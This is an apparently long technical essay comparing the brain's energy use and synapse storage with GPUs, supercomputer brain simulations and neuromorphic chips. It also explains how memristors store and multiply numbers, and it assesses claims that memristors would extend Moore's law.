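An H100 uses up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. Whether it is less efficient depends on how many operations the brain performs. The next table divides the brain's 20 watts by several estimates of that number, then gives the power that computers would need to match each estimate. The last column uses the efficiency of KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse. According to Nvidia, KAIROS leads the Green500 ranking of efficient supercomputers with 73.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt at 64 bits. The next two machines on TOP500's Green500 list are within 6% of that figure.

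| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's energy per operation | Power for H100s, 16-bit | Power at KAIROS's efficiency, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 picojoules | 7 W | 136 W |
| 10^15 | 0.02 picojoules | 700 W | 14 kW |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-4 picojoules | 70 kW | 1.4 MW |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^-5 picojoules | 700 kW | 14 MW |
| 10^21 | 2 × 10^-8 picojoules | 700 MW | 14 GW |

If the brain performs about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is Grace's conversion of Moravec's estimate, it is as energy-efficient as the H100. At lower estimates, the chip is more efficient. At 10^21 FLOP/s, each of the brain's operations would use only seven times the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit at body temperature, which is a reason to doubt estimates that high.

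If the 200,000 accelerators in xAI's Colossus cluster use 700 watts each, they need 140 megawatts, as much as seven million brains. By Carlsmith's central estimate, they do as much arithmetic as 200,000 brains, so the brain is again 35 times as efficient, not counting the cluster's power for cooling and networking.

These figures assume that the chips run at full speed, which they don't when simulating neurons. Measuring the energy used for each spike that reaches a synapse avoids the estimates of FLOP/s altogether. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 nanojoules on some of the most efficient hardware yet tried. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second, the brain uses 0.2 picojoules for each, about 66,000 times less. At 13 nanojoules, simulating the whole brain in real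 time would take 1.3 megawatts. An H100 at full speed could do nearly 19,000 operations with 13 nanojoules, so very little of that energy can be going into adding a synapse's strength to a total.

### What happened when people simulated brains

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses. It ran hundreds of times slower than real time on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer calling the announcement a hoax. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point, leaving out its branches and most of its chemistry, so the result did not come close to even an ant's brain. IBM's paper had claimed only that the simulation was on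 the scale of a cat's cortex in its number of neurons and synapses, but the publicity made it easy to think IBM was claiming more.

Both IBM and Markram had a point, but forecasts depend on which level of detail is being simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 operations per second is for networks of simple neurons like IBM's, while the detail Markram wanted is closer to their estimate of 10^22.

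The table lists some of the largest simulations since then, along with a small one that set a speed record.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Dawn | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | hundreds of times slower |
| 2012 | Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 times slower |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times slower |
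| 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times slower |
| 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million, in detail | 26 billion | 32 times slower |
| 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not published |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | 22.7 times faster |

A computer with enough FLOP/s to match a brain may still be far from able to simulate one. The K computer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. When Japanese and German researchers used it to simulate about a tenth of the brain's 10^14 synapses, one second of activity took forty minutes. It therefore fell short of simulating a whole brain in real time by a factor of about 24,000. This doesn't refute Carlsmith's estimate, which is for doing what the brain does with the best software, not for tracking the voltage of every neuron.

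The 2024 run comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, built the network from brain scans of one of the researchers. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired 7 times a second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Four times as many spikes less than doubled the run time, so much of that time did not depend on the number of spikes. GPU memory limited how many neurons each chip could hold. Limited bandwidth also forced the group to use at most 1,000 synapses per neuron, although some real neurons have 10,000. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), on the same project, identifies memory size and the bandwidth of memory and communication as the bottleneck, rather than computation.

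The clearest figures come from a simulation on LineShine. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of its nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak 64-bit speed. LineShine does no better on HPCG, a standard test that moves a lot of data. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), it leads that ranking with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its LINPACK score. One reason the simulation used so little of the hardware's capacity is that spikes make very short messages, which averaged 357 bytes, while network links need several thousand bytes to work efficiently. Feng and colleagues give run times of just under fifty minutes but do not say how much brain activity that covered, so the simulation's speed cannot be compared with that of others.

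The model needs at least 4,608 nodes, which have 2.65 petabytes of memory in total, or 27 bytes for each synapse. Other simulators need similar amounts. IBM's had 16 bytes for each synapse, and the K computer's used 24. In Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, each GPU had about 25 bytes of memory for each synapse it held. A brain's physical wiring determines where each synapse leads, but a simulator must store that destination as well as the synapse's strength. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Storing 10^14 synapses at 16 to 27 bytes each would take between 20,000 and 34,000 H100s.

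Feng and colleagues can save memory by discarding the synapses and regenerating them from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22%. The method works because the connections are random and never change. It could not regenerate the synapses of a brain that had learned something, because what the brain learned is stored in their individual strengths. Neither the Fudan model nor LineShine's includes learning.

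Golosio and colleagues store every synapse. They ran 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs and estimate from memory measurements that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold 10^14 synapses and 20 billion neurons, about the numbers in the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported this estimate as if the team had already shown that such a network could run on JUPITER.

According to Golosio and colleagues, communication between nodes is the main bottleneck for simple neurons, while detailed neurons put more of the burden on computation. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had about 62 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million on LineShine, because each of its detailed neurons required solving many equations. It still reached only an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, under 2% of Fugaku's LINPACK score.

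### Chips with memory beside the arithmetic

The four Graphcore chips in the table show the effect of faster access to data. Graphcore designed them for machine learning and gave each of their many small processors its own fast memory on the chip. Schöfmann and colleagues used them to simulate the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex. They write that processors in ordinary computers spend most of their time waiting for data when running this kind of model. The Graphcore chips ran it 22.7 times faster than real time, just ahead of the previous record. With eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time at best, because the network already fit on four and spreading it further gained little but required more communication.

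On-chip memory takes up a lot of area, so chips have little of it. Storing 10^14 synapses in on-chip memory would take 1.3 million Graphcore chips.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, make the same trade. They keep the synapses next to the arithmetic and send a message only when a neuron fires. Intel delivered its largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2.6 kilowatts. Intel gives its memory bandwidth as 16,000 terabytes a second, sixteen times what the 100-terabyte example requires. But holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would use up to 2 megawatts. In 2025 Zhejiang University announced a machine with over 2 billion neurons but 100 billion synapses, fewer than Hala Point.

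IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 looks far more efficient. According to Katti and colleagues, it holds 256 million synapses and performs 400 billion synaptic operations per joule. Each operation therefore takes 2.5 picojoules, within about a factor of ten of the brain's figure. About 390,000 of these chips would hold 10^14 synapses and use only 25 kilowatts, not counting the links between them. TrueNorth saves energy partly by restricting the strengths, delays and behaviour that its circuits can represent. The advantage of such chips mostly disappears for ordinary arithmetic. Loihi 2 performs 15 trillion operations per joule, less than three times as many as the H100.

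### Why AI may not need the brain's memory traffic

Present AI models use memory very differently. Their weights, the numbers that correspond to synaptic strengths, usually sit in large tables where a weight's position determines what it connects, so each weight needs only one or two bytes and no address. More importantly, a computer can fetch a weight once and use it for many inputs. A server answering 300 users at once multiplies each weight by 300 numbers and adds the results, performing the 600 operations needed to keep an H100 busy. Training allows even more reuse, because the computer processes thousands of words together.

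Each synapse in a brain serves one person at one moment. To recognise an edge anywhere in view, the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field, while an image-recognition program can apply one small set of weights to the whole picture. An AI system might therefore do the same work with far fewer stored numbers than a brain has synapses. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4 at over a trillion weights, about a hundredth of 10^14. At one byte each, a trillion weights fit in the memory of 13 H100s.

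Sharing weights also lowers the cost per copy of a model as large as the brain. The 1,250 H100s that hold 100 terabytes can do 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 1,250 copies at Carlsmith's central estimate. If the copies share the weights, the hardware still costs $37.5 million in total, or $30,000 per copy. The first brain-sized AI would be expensive because of the memory it needs, but running another thousand on the same hardware would add little to the cost, which would make Shulman and Sandberg's hardware overhang larger. The saving shrinks if each copy needs a lot of working memory, and it disappears if the copies learn different things, because their weights then differ.

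Reuse helps less when one user wants a fast answer. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at each step and has to read its weights from memory again for the next. For a model that fills the memory of its H100s and uses all its weights at each step, the limit is 42 steps a second, with the arithmetic circuits idle more than 99% of the time. Many models now use only some of their weights at each step, which raises the limit. The model also keeps a record of each conversation, which grows with the text and cannot be reused for other users. Katti and colleagues argue that memory, not arithmetic, has limited AI hardware since about 2020, when language models outgrew the memory of a single GPU. They propose replacing today's memory with devices, such as memristors, that keep their contents without power and can compute on them.

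## How memristors store numbers and multiply with them

Chua's 1971 proposal for the memristor started from a gap in circuit theory.

### Chua's fourth component

Four quantities describe a simple circuit: current, voltage, charge and magnetic flux. They form six pairs. Definitions link two of the pairs, because charge is current added up over time and flux is voltage added up over time. Three familiar components link three more. A resistor relates voltage to current, a capacitor relates charge to voltage, and an inductor, usually a coil of wire, relates flux to current. No component related flux to charge, so Chua proposed one and defined its memristance M by

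dφ = M × dq

where dφ and dq are small changes in flux and charge. Over a short time, the change in flux is voltage multiplied by time and the change in charge is current multiplied by time. M is therefore voltage divided by current, which is a resistance in ohms. If M is constant, the component is an ordinary resistor. If M depends on q, the total charge that has passed through, the resistance carries a record of past current. Sending the same charge back the other way restores the old value.

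Engineers look for this behaviour by swinging the voltage up and down and plotting the current against it. An ordinary resistor gives a straight line, but a memristor gives a loop because its resistance is different when the voltage is rising than when it is falling. The loop narrows to a point at zero voltage, where no current flows, so engineers call it a pinched hysteresis loop. If the voltage swings very fast, too little charge passes in each swing to change the resistance, and the loop narrows to a line.

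### The HP device and its model

*The missing memristor found* (Strukov, Snider and colleagues, 2008), the letter to Nature in which Williams's team announced its device, models a thin film of titanium dioxide between two metal contacts. Part of the film lacks some of its oxygen and conducts well, while the rest conducts poorly. The gaps where oxygen is missing act as positive charges, so a voltage across the film pushes them along and moves the boundary between the two parts.

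Let D be the thickness of the film and w the thickness of the part that conducts well. R_on is the resistance the film would have if all of it conducted well, and R_off the resistance if none of it did. The current i passes through one part and then the other, so their resistances add up, and the voltage is

v = [R_on × w/D + R_off × (1 − w/D)] × i

The boundary moves at a speed equal to the electric field in the conducting part multiplied by the mobility μ, which measures how readily the gaps drift. The field is R_on × i/D, so the speed is μ × R_on × i/D. Adding this up over time replaces the current with the charge q, which gives w = μ × R_on × q/D. Putting this into the voltage equation, and ignoring R_on where it is much smaller than R_off, gives

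M(q) = R_off × (1 − μ × R_on × q/D²)

In one of the letter's simulations, D is 10 nanometres, μ is 10^-10 square centimetres per volt-second, R_on is 100 ohms and R_off is 16,000 ohms. The boundary crosses the whole film after 100 microcoulombs of charge have flowed, a figure given by D²/(μ × R_on). After half that charge, the resistance has fallen to about 8,000 ohms.

Because of the D² in the formula, the effect is a million times stronger in a film one nanometre thick than in one a micrometre thick. Shrinking therefore helps a memristor, whereas drifting atoms spoil a transistor as it shrinks. Hayes (2011) put a practical film at about 10 nanometres thick, or 25 to 30 atoms.

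The formula holds only while the boundary is inside the film. Once the boundary reaches a contact, more charge has no effect, so the charge count no longer determines the resistance. For such cases, Strukov and colleagues used a wider class called memristive systems, which Chua and Sung-Mo Kang had defined in 1976. The resistance of these systems can also depend on other things, such as the current at that moment.

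The model also switches too slowly. With the numbers above and a steady 1 volt, an insulating film takes 0.8 seconds to switch on, while real oxide cells can switch in nanoseconds. Part of the difference comes from the materials and voltages, and part from the model's assumption that drift speed rises in proportion to the electric field. One volt across 10 nanometres is a million volts per centimetre, and in fields that strong the speed rises much more steeply. Strukov and colleagues expected this and simulated one form of nonlinear drift.

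### How oxide cells switch in practice

In most of today's oxide cells, a thin conducting filament forms and breaks inside the film. *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* (Pyo, 2026) describes this process for cells made of materials such as hafnium oxide.

A new cell is an insulator. A single strong pulse, called forming, creates a field of more than 10 million volts per centimetre and drives oxygen ions towards one electrode. The gaps they leave join up into a filament. The circuit has to limit the current during this step, or the film breaks down permanently. A later pulse, called reset, sends oxygen back into the gaps and breaks the filament, which raises the resistance. A set pulse rebuilds the filament at a lower voltage than forming. The circuit reads the cell with a voltage too weak, or a pulse too short, to change it noticeably.

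Reset can run away because current heats the filament most at its narrowest point, where it then dissolves faster, and the narrower filament heats up further. This abrupt change suits a memory that stores only 0 and 1, but storing intermediate values requires stopping the change partway, with a filament of controlled thickness. Other cells change resistance evenly over the whole contact area, and Pyo reports that they tend to give smoother steps.

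Several of the largest experimental chips use phase-change memory instead. Heat pulses switch a spot of material in each cell between a crystal, which conducts well, and a disordered glass, which conducts poorly. These cells also have two terminals and keep their resistance without power, so they count as memristors in the broad sense.

### Whether these cells are Chua's memristor

Chua later widened his definition. Abraham (2018), in *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element*, quotes a version that counts any two-terminal device as a memristor if it shows a pinched loop for every repeating input that alternates in direction. Chua (2015), in *Everything You Wish to Know About Memristors But Are Afraid to Ask*, divided memristors into ideal, generic and extended types. Most of the dispute is about the ideal type, whose resistance depends on charge alone.

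*An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors* (Kim, Pershin and colleagues, 2019) tested this directly. The group connected a cell in series with a capacitor, so that the same current flowed through both. Once the capacitor has fully discharged, the net charge through the cell is zero, so an ideal memristor must be back at its starting resistance. A copper and silicon dioxide cell that started at 53,000 ohms was still at that resistance after a 0.4-volt pulse, but stayed at 19,500 ohms after a 1-volt pulse. Commercial cells from Knowm also failed the test. For tantalum oxide cells, the group used a detailed model from HP researchers and found that the same charge gave different resistances at different voltages.

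The 0.4-volt result also explains why a useful memory cell should fail the test. The cell's resistance barely changes below a threshold voltage, so a circuit can read it many times without disturbing the stored value. In an ideal memristor, every read would shift the stored value slightly unless the circuit then sent an equal charge back.

Meuffels and Soni (2012) raised a related thermodynamic objection in *Fundamental Issues and Problems in the Realization of Memristors*. They argued that the HP model violates Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. In the model, a given charge moves the boundary by the same distance however slowly it flows, and halving the current halves the energy used, so a slow enough current could rewrite the cell with almost no energy. The model leaves out the energy barrier that a real cell needs to hold its state.

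Vongehr and Meng (2015), in *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found*, objected on different grounds, reading Chua's 1971 paper as predicting a device that depends on magnetism, as a real inductor does. In HP's cell, "flux" is only voltage added up over time, and the cell would work just as well in a world without magnetic fields. They add that researchers had known about switching in such films since the 1960s. Strukov and colleagues had already taken the opposite view, that the mathematics requires only a nonlinear relation between charge and flux.

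In 2019 a group that included Chua announced a "real memristor" made from a wire and a magnetic core. Pershin, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental demonstration of the memristor test*, built a slightly modified version with ferrite cores. The core stayed magnetised after the capacitor had discharged, so the device also failed the test, and they classed it as an inductor with memory. The journal had by then retracted the original paper.

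The test results matter more for computing than the name does, because they mean that nobody can set one of these cells accurately by delivering a measured amount of charge. Instead, the writing circuit has to send a pulse, read the resistance and repeat until the value is close enough.

### The crossbar as a dense memory

A crossbar with a thousand wires in each direction has room for a million memristor cells. In 2008, Science News printed an image of HP's cells on wires about 50 nanometres wide. If the gaps between wires are equally wide, a square centimetre holds 10^10 cells and a square metre holds 10^14. Stacking the cells in several layers would reduce the area needed.

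Reading a single cell is difficult because current also flows through other cells. Suppose a two-by-two crossbar has one cell at a million ohms and three at 10,000 ohms. A voltage applied across the first cell's two wires also drives current through the other three cells in series, which together have a resistance of only 30,000 ohms. The circuit therefore measures about 29,000 ohms, and the first cell's high resistance appears low. Larger grids have many more of these paths.

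Designers limit leakage through unchosen cells by putting a selector in series with each cell. One kind is a two-terminal device that passes almost no current below a threshold voltage. The circuit puts the full voltage across the chosen cell and half of it across the others on the same two wires. To keep the total leakage below a tenth of the signal on a wire with 1,000 cells, each of the other 999 has to pass less than about a ten-thousandth of the chosen cell's current. Two-terminal selectors suit stacking because they fit between the wires.

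The other kind of selector is a transistor. It isolates the cell well, but it occupies silicon under the grid, which makes stacking difficult. A single layer with one transistor per cell also cannot be denser than the transistors themselves, so it cannot deliver the 100-fold density advantage that Williams described. Themis Prodromakis, an electronics engineer at the University of Edinburgh who builds memristors on top of ordinary transistor circuits, told *Ingenia* ("Memristors go mainstream", 2025) that transistors are still needed to control the memristors.

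Stacking could also save energy by shortening wires. Katti and colleagues write that the energy use of a flat crossbar system grows with the square of the number of units, and that stacked memory could lower the exponent from 2 to nearly 1.5. Doubling the number of units would then multiply energy use by about 2.8 instead of 4. This works only if few units are active at once, because heat doesn't escape easily from the inner layers.

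### The crossbar as a multiplier

A crossbar multiplies a neural network's inputs by its table of weights and adds up the results. The current through each cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance (one divided by its resistance), by Ohm's law. The currents that flow into the same wire then add up, by Kirchhoff's current law.

Take two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (millionths of an ampere per volt):

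| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 50 | 20 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 10 | 40 |

With the columns held at zero volts, column 1 collects 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 microamps, and column 2 collects 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 microamps. The crossbar does all four multiplications and both additions at once, without moving the weights. A conductance cannot be negative, so chips commonly use two cells for each weight and subtract one from the other. For example, a weight of −30 could be stored as a cell at 10 minus a cell at 40.

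These four cells use 3.3 microwatts. If the currents settle and the circuit reads them within 10 nanoseconds, the array uses 0.033 picojoules, or about 0.008 picojoules per multiplication. Horowitz's figure for a digital 32-bit multiplication, which is far more precise, was 4 picojoules. A bigger grid takes hardly any more steps, because all its cells work at the same time. Pyo points out that this applies only to the analogue step. A complete operation also includes converting the signals, waiting for the wires to settle and, for precise numbers, repeating the calculation several times.

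### Where the errors and the energy come from

The current comes to 11 microamps only if the cells hold exactly the right conductances. Cells made the same way differ from one another, and the same cell ends up at a slightly different conductance each time a circuit writes to it. The conductance also fluctuates as stray charges near the filament come and go. Over longer periods it drifts because the atoms that set it keep moving.

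Some of these errors cancel. If 256 cells contribute equally and each is off by about 5% at random, their sum is off by only about 0.3%. But networks have both positive and negative weights, so the correct answer is often a small difference between two large sums, and the error in those sums can be as large as the answer.

Wires also cause errors. In a column of 256 cells that each carry 10 microamps, the wire carries 2.6 milliamps, and its resistance uses up part of the voltage, so distant cells contribute less than they should. An array of 256 such columns would draw about two thirds of an amp. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022), in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, explain that designers usually avoid such large currents by switching on only some of the rows at a time, which gives up much of the crossbar's speed.

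The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip must turn input numbers into voltages and output currents back into numbers. An 8-bit output converter typically uses roughly a picojoule per reading. In the two-by-two example, two readings would use about 60 times as much energy as the array. In a column of 256 cells, one reading covers 256 multiplications and adds only about 0.004 picojoules to each. Larger arrays therefore use less conversion energy per multiplication, but they worsen the wire losses. Converters also take up a lot of space, so on many chips several columns take turns using one.

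Wan and colleagues reduced these demands by measuring voltage instead of current. Their chip leaves each column unconnected and lets it settle at the average of the row voltages, weighted by conductance. In the example above, the conductances in each column add up to 60, so column 1 settles at 11/60, or 0.183 volts, and column 2 at 8/60, or 0.133 volts. Digital circuits then multiply by 60 to recover the answers. No large current has to flow out of the array, so all the rows and columns can operate at the same time.

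More precise inputs still take longer to process. The chip feeds in an input one binary digit at a time and samples the result once for the lowest digit, twice for the next and four times for the one after that. Each extra digit roughly doubles the number of samples, so the chip splits inputs longer than four digits into two parts and handles each separately.

### Why training is harder than running

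To run a trained network, a chip has to write each weight only once and can then read it for as long as the value lasts. The chip can write the weights slowly and carefully, and engineers can train the network in advance to tolerate small errors. Training, by contrast, changes the weights over and over.

The usual training method sends error signals backwards through the same weights, which a crossbar can do easily if the circuit applies voltages to the columns and reads the currents from the rows. In the example, applying 0.2 and 0.1 volts to the columns produces currents of 12 and 6 microamps in the rows.

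Updating the weights is difficult because training needs many tiny increases and decreases that add up correctly. A 4-bit cell has only 16 levels, and most updates are much smaller than one level. Memristors also respond unevenly to upward and downward pulses. If an upward pulse adds 1 microsiemens and a downward pulse removes 1.5, then twenty of each lower the weight by 10 microsiemens when they should cancel out. Reading and correcting every cell after every update would fix this, but it would use up much of the time and energy that the crossbar saves.

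Cells also wear out. *What are memristors?*, from the University of the Balearic Islands, lists endurance above 120 billion switching cycles and retention of over 15 years. These are best results and may come from different devices. Cells made in commercial manufacturing processes are often rated for only 10,000 to a million cycles. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments in batches of up to 3.2 million, so it updated the weights roughly 100,000 times. At ten pulses per update, that would be about a million cycles. A chip that learned from one fragment at a time would need 300 billion updates, more than the best cells on the university's list are known to survive.

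For these reasons, most neuromorphic chips use weights from networks trained on GPUs, as Katti and colleagues report. Larger claims about training are mostly forecasts. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analogue in-memory chips could train networks 100 to 1,000 times as efficiently as GPUs. Prodromakis told Ingenia that the technology might use up to 1,000 times less power, which is also a forecast and not a measurement from a chip.

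### What the chips have done

Early experiments often measured a few cells and simulated the rest of the network in software. Wan and colleagues warn that this tends to overstate accuracy, because the simulation leaves out some of the hardware's faults. They ran complete test sets on their chip, NeuRRAM, which has 48 cores of 256 by 256 cells, or about 3 million cells. It matched the accuracy of software that used 4-bit weights, correctly identifying 99.0% of handwritten digits, 84.7% of spoken commands and 85.7% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The best software gets more than 99% on CIFAR-10 with much larger networks.

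Wan and colleagues found that NeuRRAM's energy-delay product, the energy of an operation multiplied by the time it takes, was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower than that of earlier RRAM chips. They measured one full 256-by-256 multiplication, which is the best case, and left out the energy for moving intermediate results, which were held on a separate programmable chip on the same board. The review *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* presents the factor of 2.3 as an energy saving over digital chips, but Wan and colleagues compared NeuRRAM with other RRAM chips.

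IBM's HERMES chip, from 2023, can be compared more directly with a GPU. It has 64 cores and about 16 million phase-change cells, and it has generated captions for photographs. According to Katti and colleagues, it performs 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fast, low-precision mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise mode, while Nvidia's H100 performs 5.65 trillion. HERMES is therefore 1.7 times as efficient as the H100 in its fast mode and less than half as efficient in its precise mode. The H100's figure is generous, because it assumes that half the weights are zero and that the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, HERMES is about 3.5 times as efficient in its fast mode and slightly less efficient in its precise mode. The H100 is also made with a newer manufacturing process, so HERMES might be more efficient if it were made with the same one.

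Another IBM chip from the same year is the largest of this group. Ambrogio and colleagues reported in Nature that it has 35 million phase-change cells and performs up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. They spread a speech recognition network with 45 million weights over five of these chips and nearly matched the accuracy of the software version. Computers outside the chips carried out the remaining digital steps.

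Learning on the chip has worked on a small scale. In Science in 2023, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University described a memristor chip that improves a network as it receives new examples. It avoids precise updates by using only the direction of each change and skipping the small ones. They tested it on controlling movement, classifying images and recognising speech. The university reported that it used about 3% as much energy as a specialised digital chip doing the same task. This result applies to small networks that adapt to a new user or setting, a much smaller task than training a language model.

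In Nature in 2023, Rao and colleagues reported 2,048 distinguishable conductance levels, or 11 bits, in cells from chips with 256-by-256 arrays. That is far more than the 4 bits NeuRRAM used, although setting a cell so finely takes extra steps. Rao and colleagues also found that weak pulses after writing could remove much of the flicker in conductance.

In a 2024 paper in Science, Song and colleagues increased precision by using several imprecise cells to store each number. Suppose the target is 63.7 and the first cell ends up at 62.0. To supply the missing 1.7, the circuit sets a second cell to 17 and counts it at a tenth of its value. If that cell ends up at 16.6, the total is 63.66, and a third cell counted at a hundredth can correct most of the remaining error. Each extra cell adds roughly another digit, but the chip needs several cells for each number. The group used this method to solve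 scientific equations on a complete memristor chip.

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues at Peking University reported in Nature Electronics a circuit that works in reverse, finding the voltages from the currents. In the two-by-two example, it would receive the currents 11 and 8 and find the voltages 0.2 and 0.1. Amplifiers feed the outputs back to the inputs until the currents match, which gives an approximate answer. The system then calculates the error in that answer, solves for the correction and repeats. With cells that store only 3 bits each, it solved equations with 16-by-16 tables to 24-bit precision.

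The group measured this precision on real chips, but its best-known claim, 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors, is an estimate of what the method could achieve. AI would also benefit less than this, because neural networks mostly multiply by tables of weights and seldom need to solve equations with them. The experiment's tables had 16 rows, while those in large language models have thousands.

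Reviews from 2026 describe the technology as still at an early stage. Pyo says engineers must overcome uneven updates, variation between cells, stray currents, wire losses and limited endurance before using these chips at scale. Katti and colleagues think HERMES's main problems are variation and having too few weights for its size, and that converter energy is a lesser problem. They expect the first uses in sensors and robots, where power is scarce and the networks are small, and doubt that such chips will soon work beside GPUs in data centres.

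### Compared with 10^14 synapses

The next table shows how many chips it would take to store one weight for each of 10^14 synapses. NeuRRAM uses two cells per weight and HERMES uses four. The figure for IBM's speech chip is based on five chips holding 45 million weights.

| Chip | Cells | Weights | Chips for 10^14 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM, 2022 | 3.1 million | 1.6 million | 64 million |
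| HERMES, 2023 | 16 million | 4 million | 25 million |
| IBM speech chip, 2023 | 35 million | 9 million | 11 million |

Even the largest chip holds less than a ten-millionth of a brain's synapses. Storing a model with a trillion weights would take about 110,000 of IBM's speech chips, or 13 H100s at one byte per weight.

The cells themselves could be small enough. At the spacing of HP's 50-nanometre wires, 4 × 10^14 cells would cover four square metres in one layer. At 144 square millimetres each, 25 million HERMES chips would cover 3,600 square metres. That is 900 times the area because the chips also contain parts that the bare grid leaves out, such as transistors, converters, digital circuits and the wiring between cores.

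This makes the shortage of memory worse than on a GPU. Sixteen HERMES chips in their fast mode can do 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, on about 100 watts. Storing the synapses takes 25 million chips, or 1.6 million times as many, whereas the ratio for the H100 was 1,250. A GPU can keep its weights in a cheaper memory and load them as needed, but a few crossbars can't do the same because rewriting their cells is slow and wears them out. Most of the 25 million chips would be idle at any moment. They could switch off to save power without losing their weights, as NeuRRAM's cores can, but they would still cost money to make.

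## Whether memristors extended Moore's law by a decade

The claim that memristors would add a decade to Moore's law comes from a December 2008 IEEE Spectrum article by Stan Williams of HP. According to insideHPC's *Finding the memristor* (2008), he argued that chips combining memristors with transistors could bring "another decade, at least" of performance improvement at the usual rate. Manufacturers would not have to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, which was becoming difficult and expensive.

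Williams and HP made several versions of this claim between 2007 and 2011. Some are about memory and others about processors, and they imply extensions of very different lengths.

### What HP expected to gain

On an ordinary chip, the wires between transistors take up much of the silicon. In HP's 2007 design, Williams and his colleague Greg Snider moved these wires into a crossbar above the transistors to make room for eight times as many transistors. Switches in the crossbar control the transistors below. The physicist Konstantin Likharev had already proposed putting the wires on top, but Williams told MIT Technology Review that no factory could place them as precisely as Likharev's version required. Williams expected HP's version to be ready for manufacturing by 2010.

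Williams planned to use memristors first in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can rewire after buying them. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a memristor crossbar could shrink an FPGA circuit to nearly a tenth of its area (Williams, 2008). FPGAs benefit more than most chips because programmable wiring takes up most of their area. If memristors could replace only half of a chip and made that half ten times smaller, the chip would shrink to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old area, a gain of about 1.8 times.

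Williams expected memristor circuits to need fewer transistors because it takes at least 15 transistors to imitate one memristor. According to Vogler (2009), he called this "an interesting way of moving Moore's Law forward". But the saving applies only to circuits that need memristor-like behavior, which the adders and multipliers in a processor don't. Chua gave a lower figure in Communications of the ACM's *Memristors*, suggesting that ten memristors might do the work of 50 transistors, or five each.

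By 2010 HP was talking mostly about memory. According to Physics World, Williams thought that flash, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, and DRAM, a computer's main memory, were both close to the limits of scaling. HP told eWeek that memristors could hold at least twice as much data as flash in the same area. *HP, Hynix to Collaborate on Memristor Memory Technology* (Burt, 2010) reported that stacking them in layers might raise a chip's capacity four- to eightfold. Williams told Silicon Valley Watcher, in *The Miraculous Memristor*, that layers could extend Moore's law "by decades". A forum thread, *HP to release memristor flash alternative in 2013, DRAM in 2014*, quotes him as saying that memory placed directly on the processor would be worth 20 years of Moore's law.

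### Converting the gains into years

A technology that improves something by a factor of F provides log2(F) doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the equivalent years of growth. The table uses a doubling time of two years.

| Claim | What improves | Factor | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memristors instead of flash | Data in the same area | 2 | 2 |
| Stacked memristor memory | Capacity per chip | 4 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
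| Crossbar above the transistors | Transistors per chip | 8 | 6 |
| FPGA with memristors | Area of the circuit | nearly 10 | 6 to 7 |
| Memristors packed more densely than transistors | Components in the same area | up to 100 | 13 |
| Memory on top of the processor | Performance | about 1,000, from his "20 years" | 20 |

A full decade requires a factor of 32. HP's main product plan, the flash replacement, was worth only two years.

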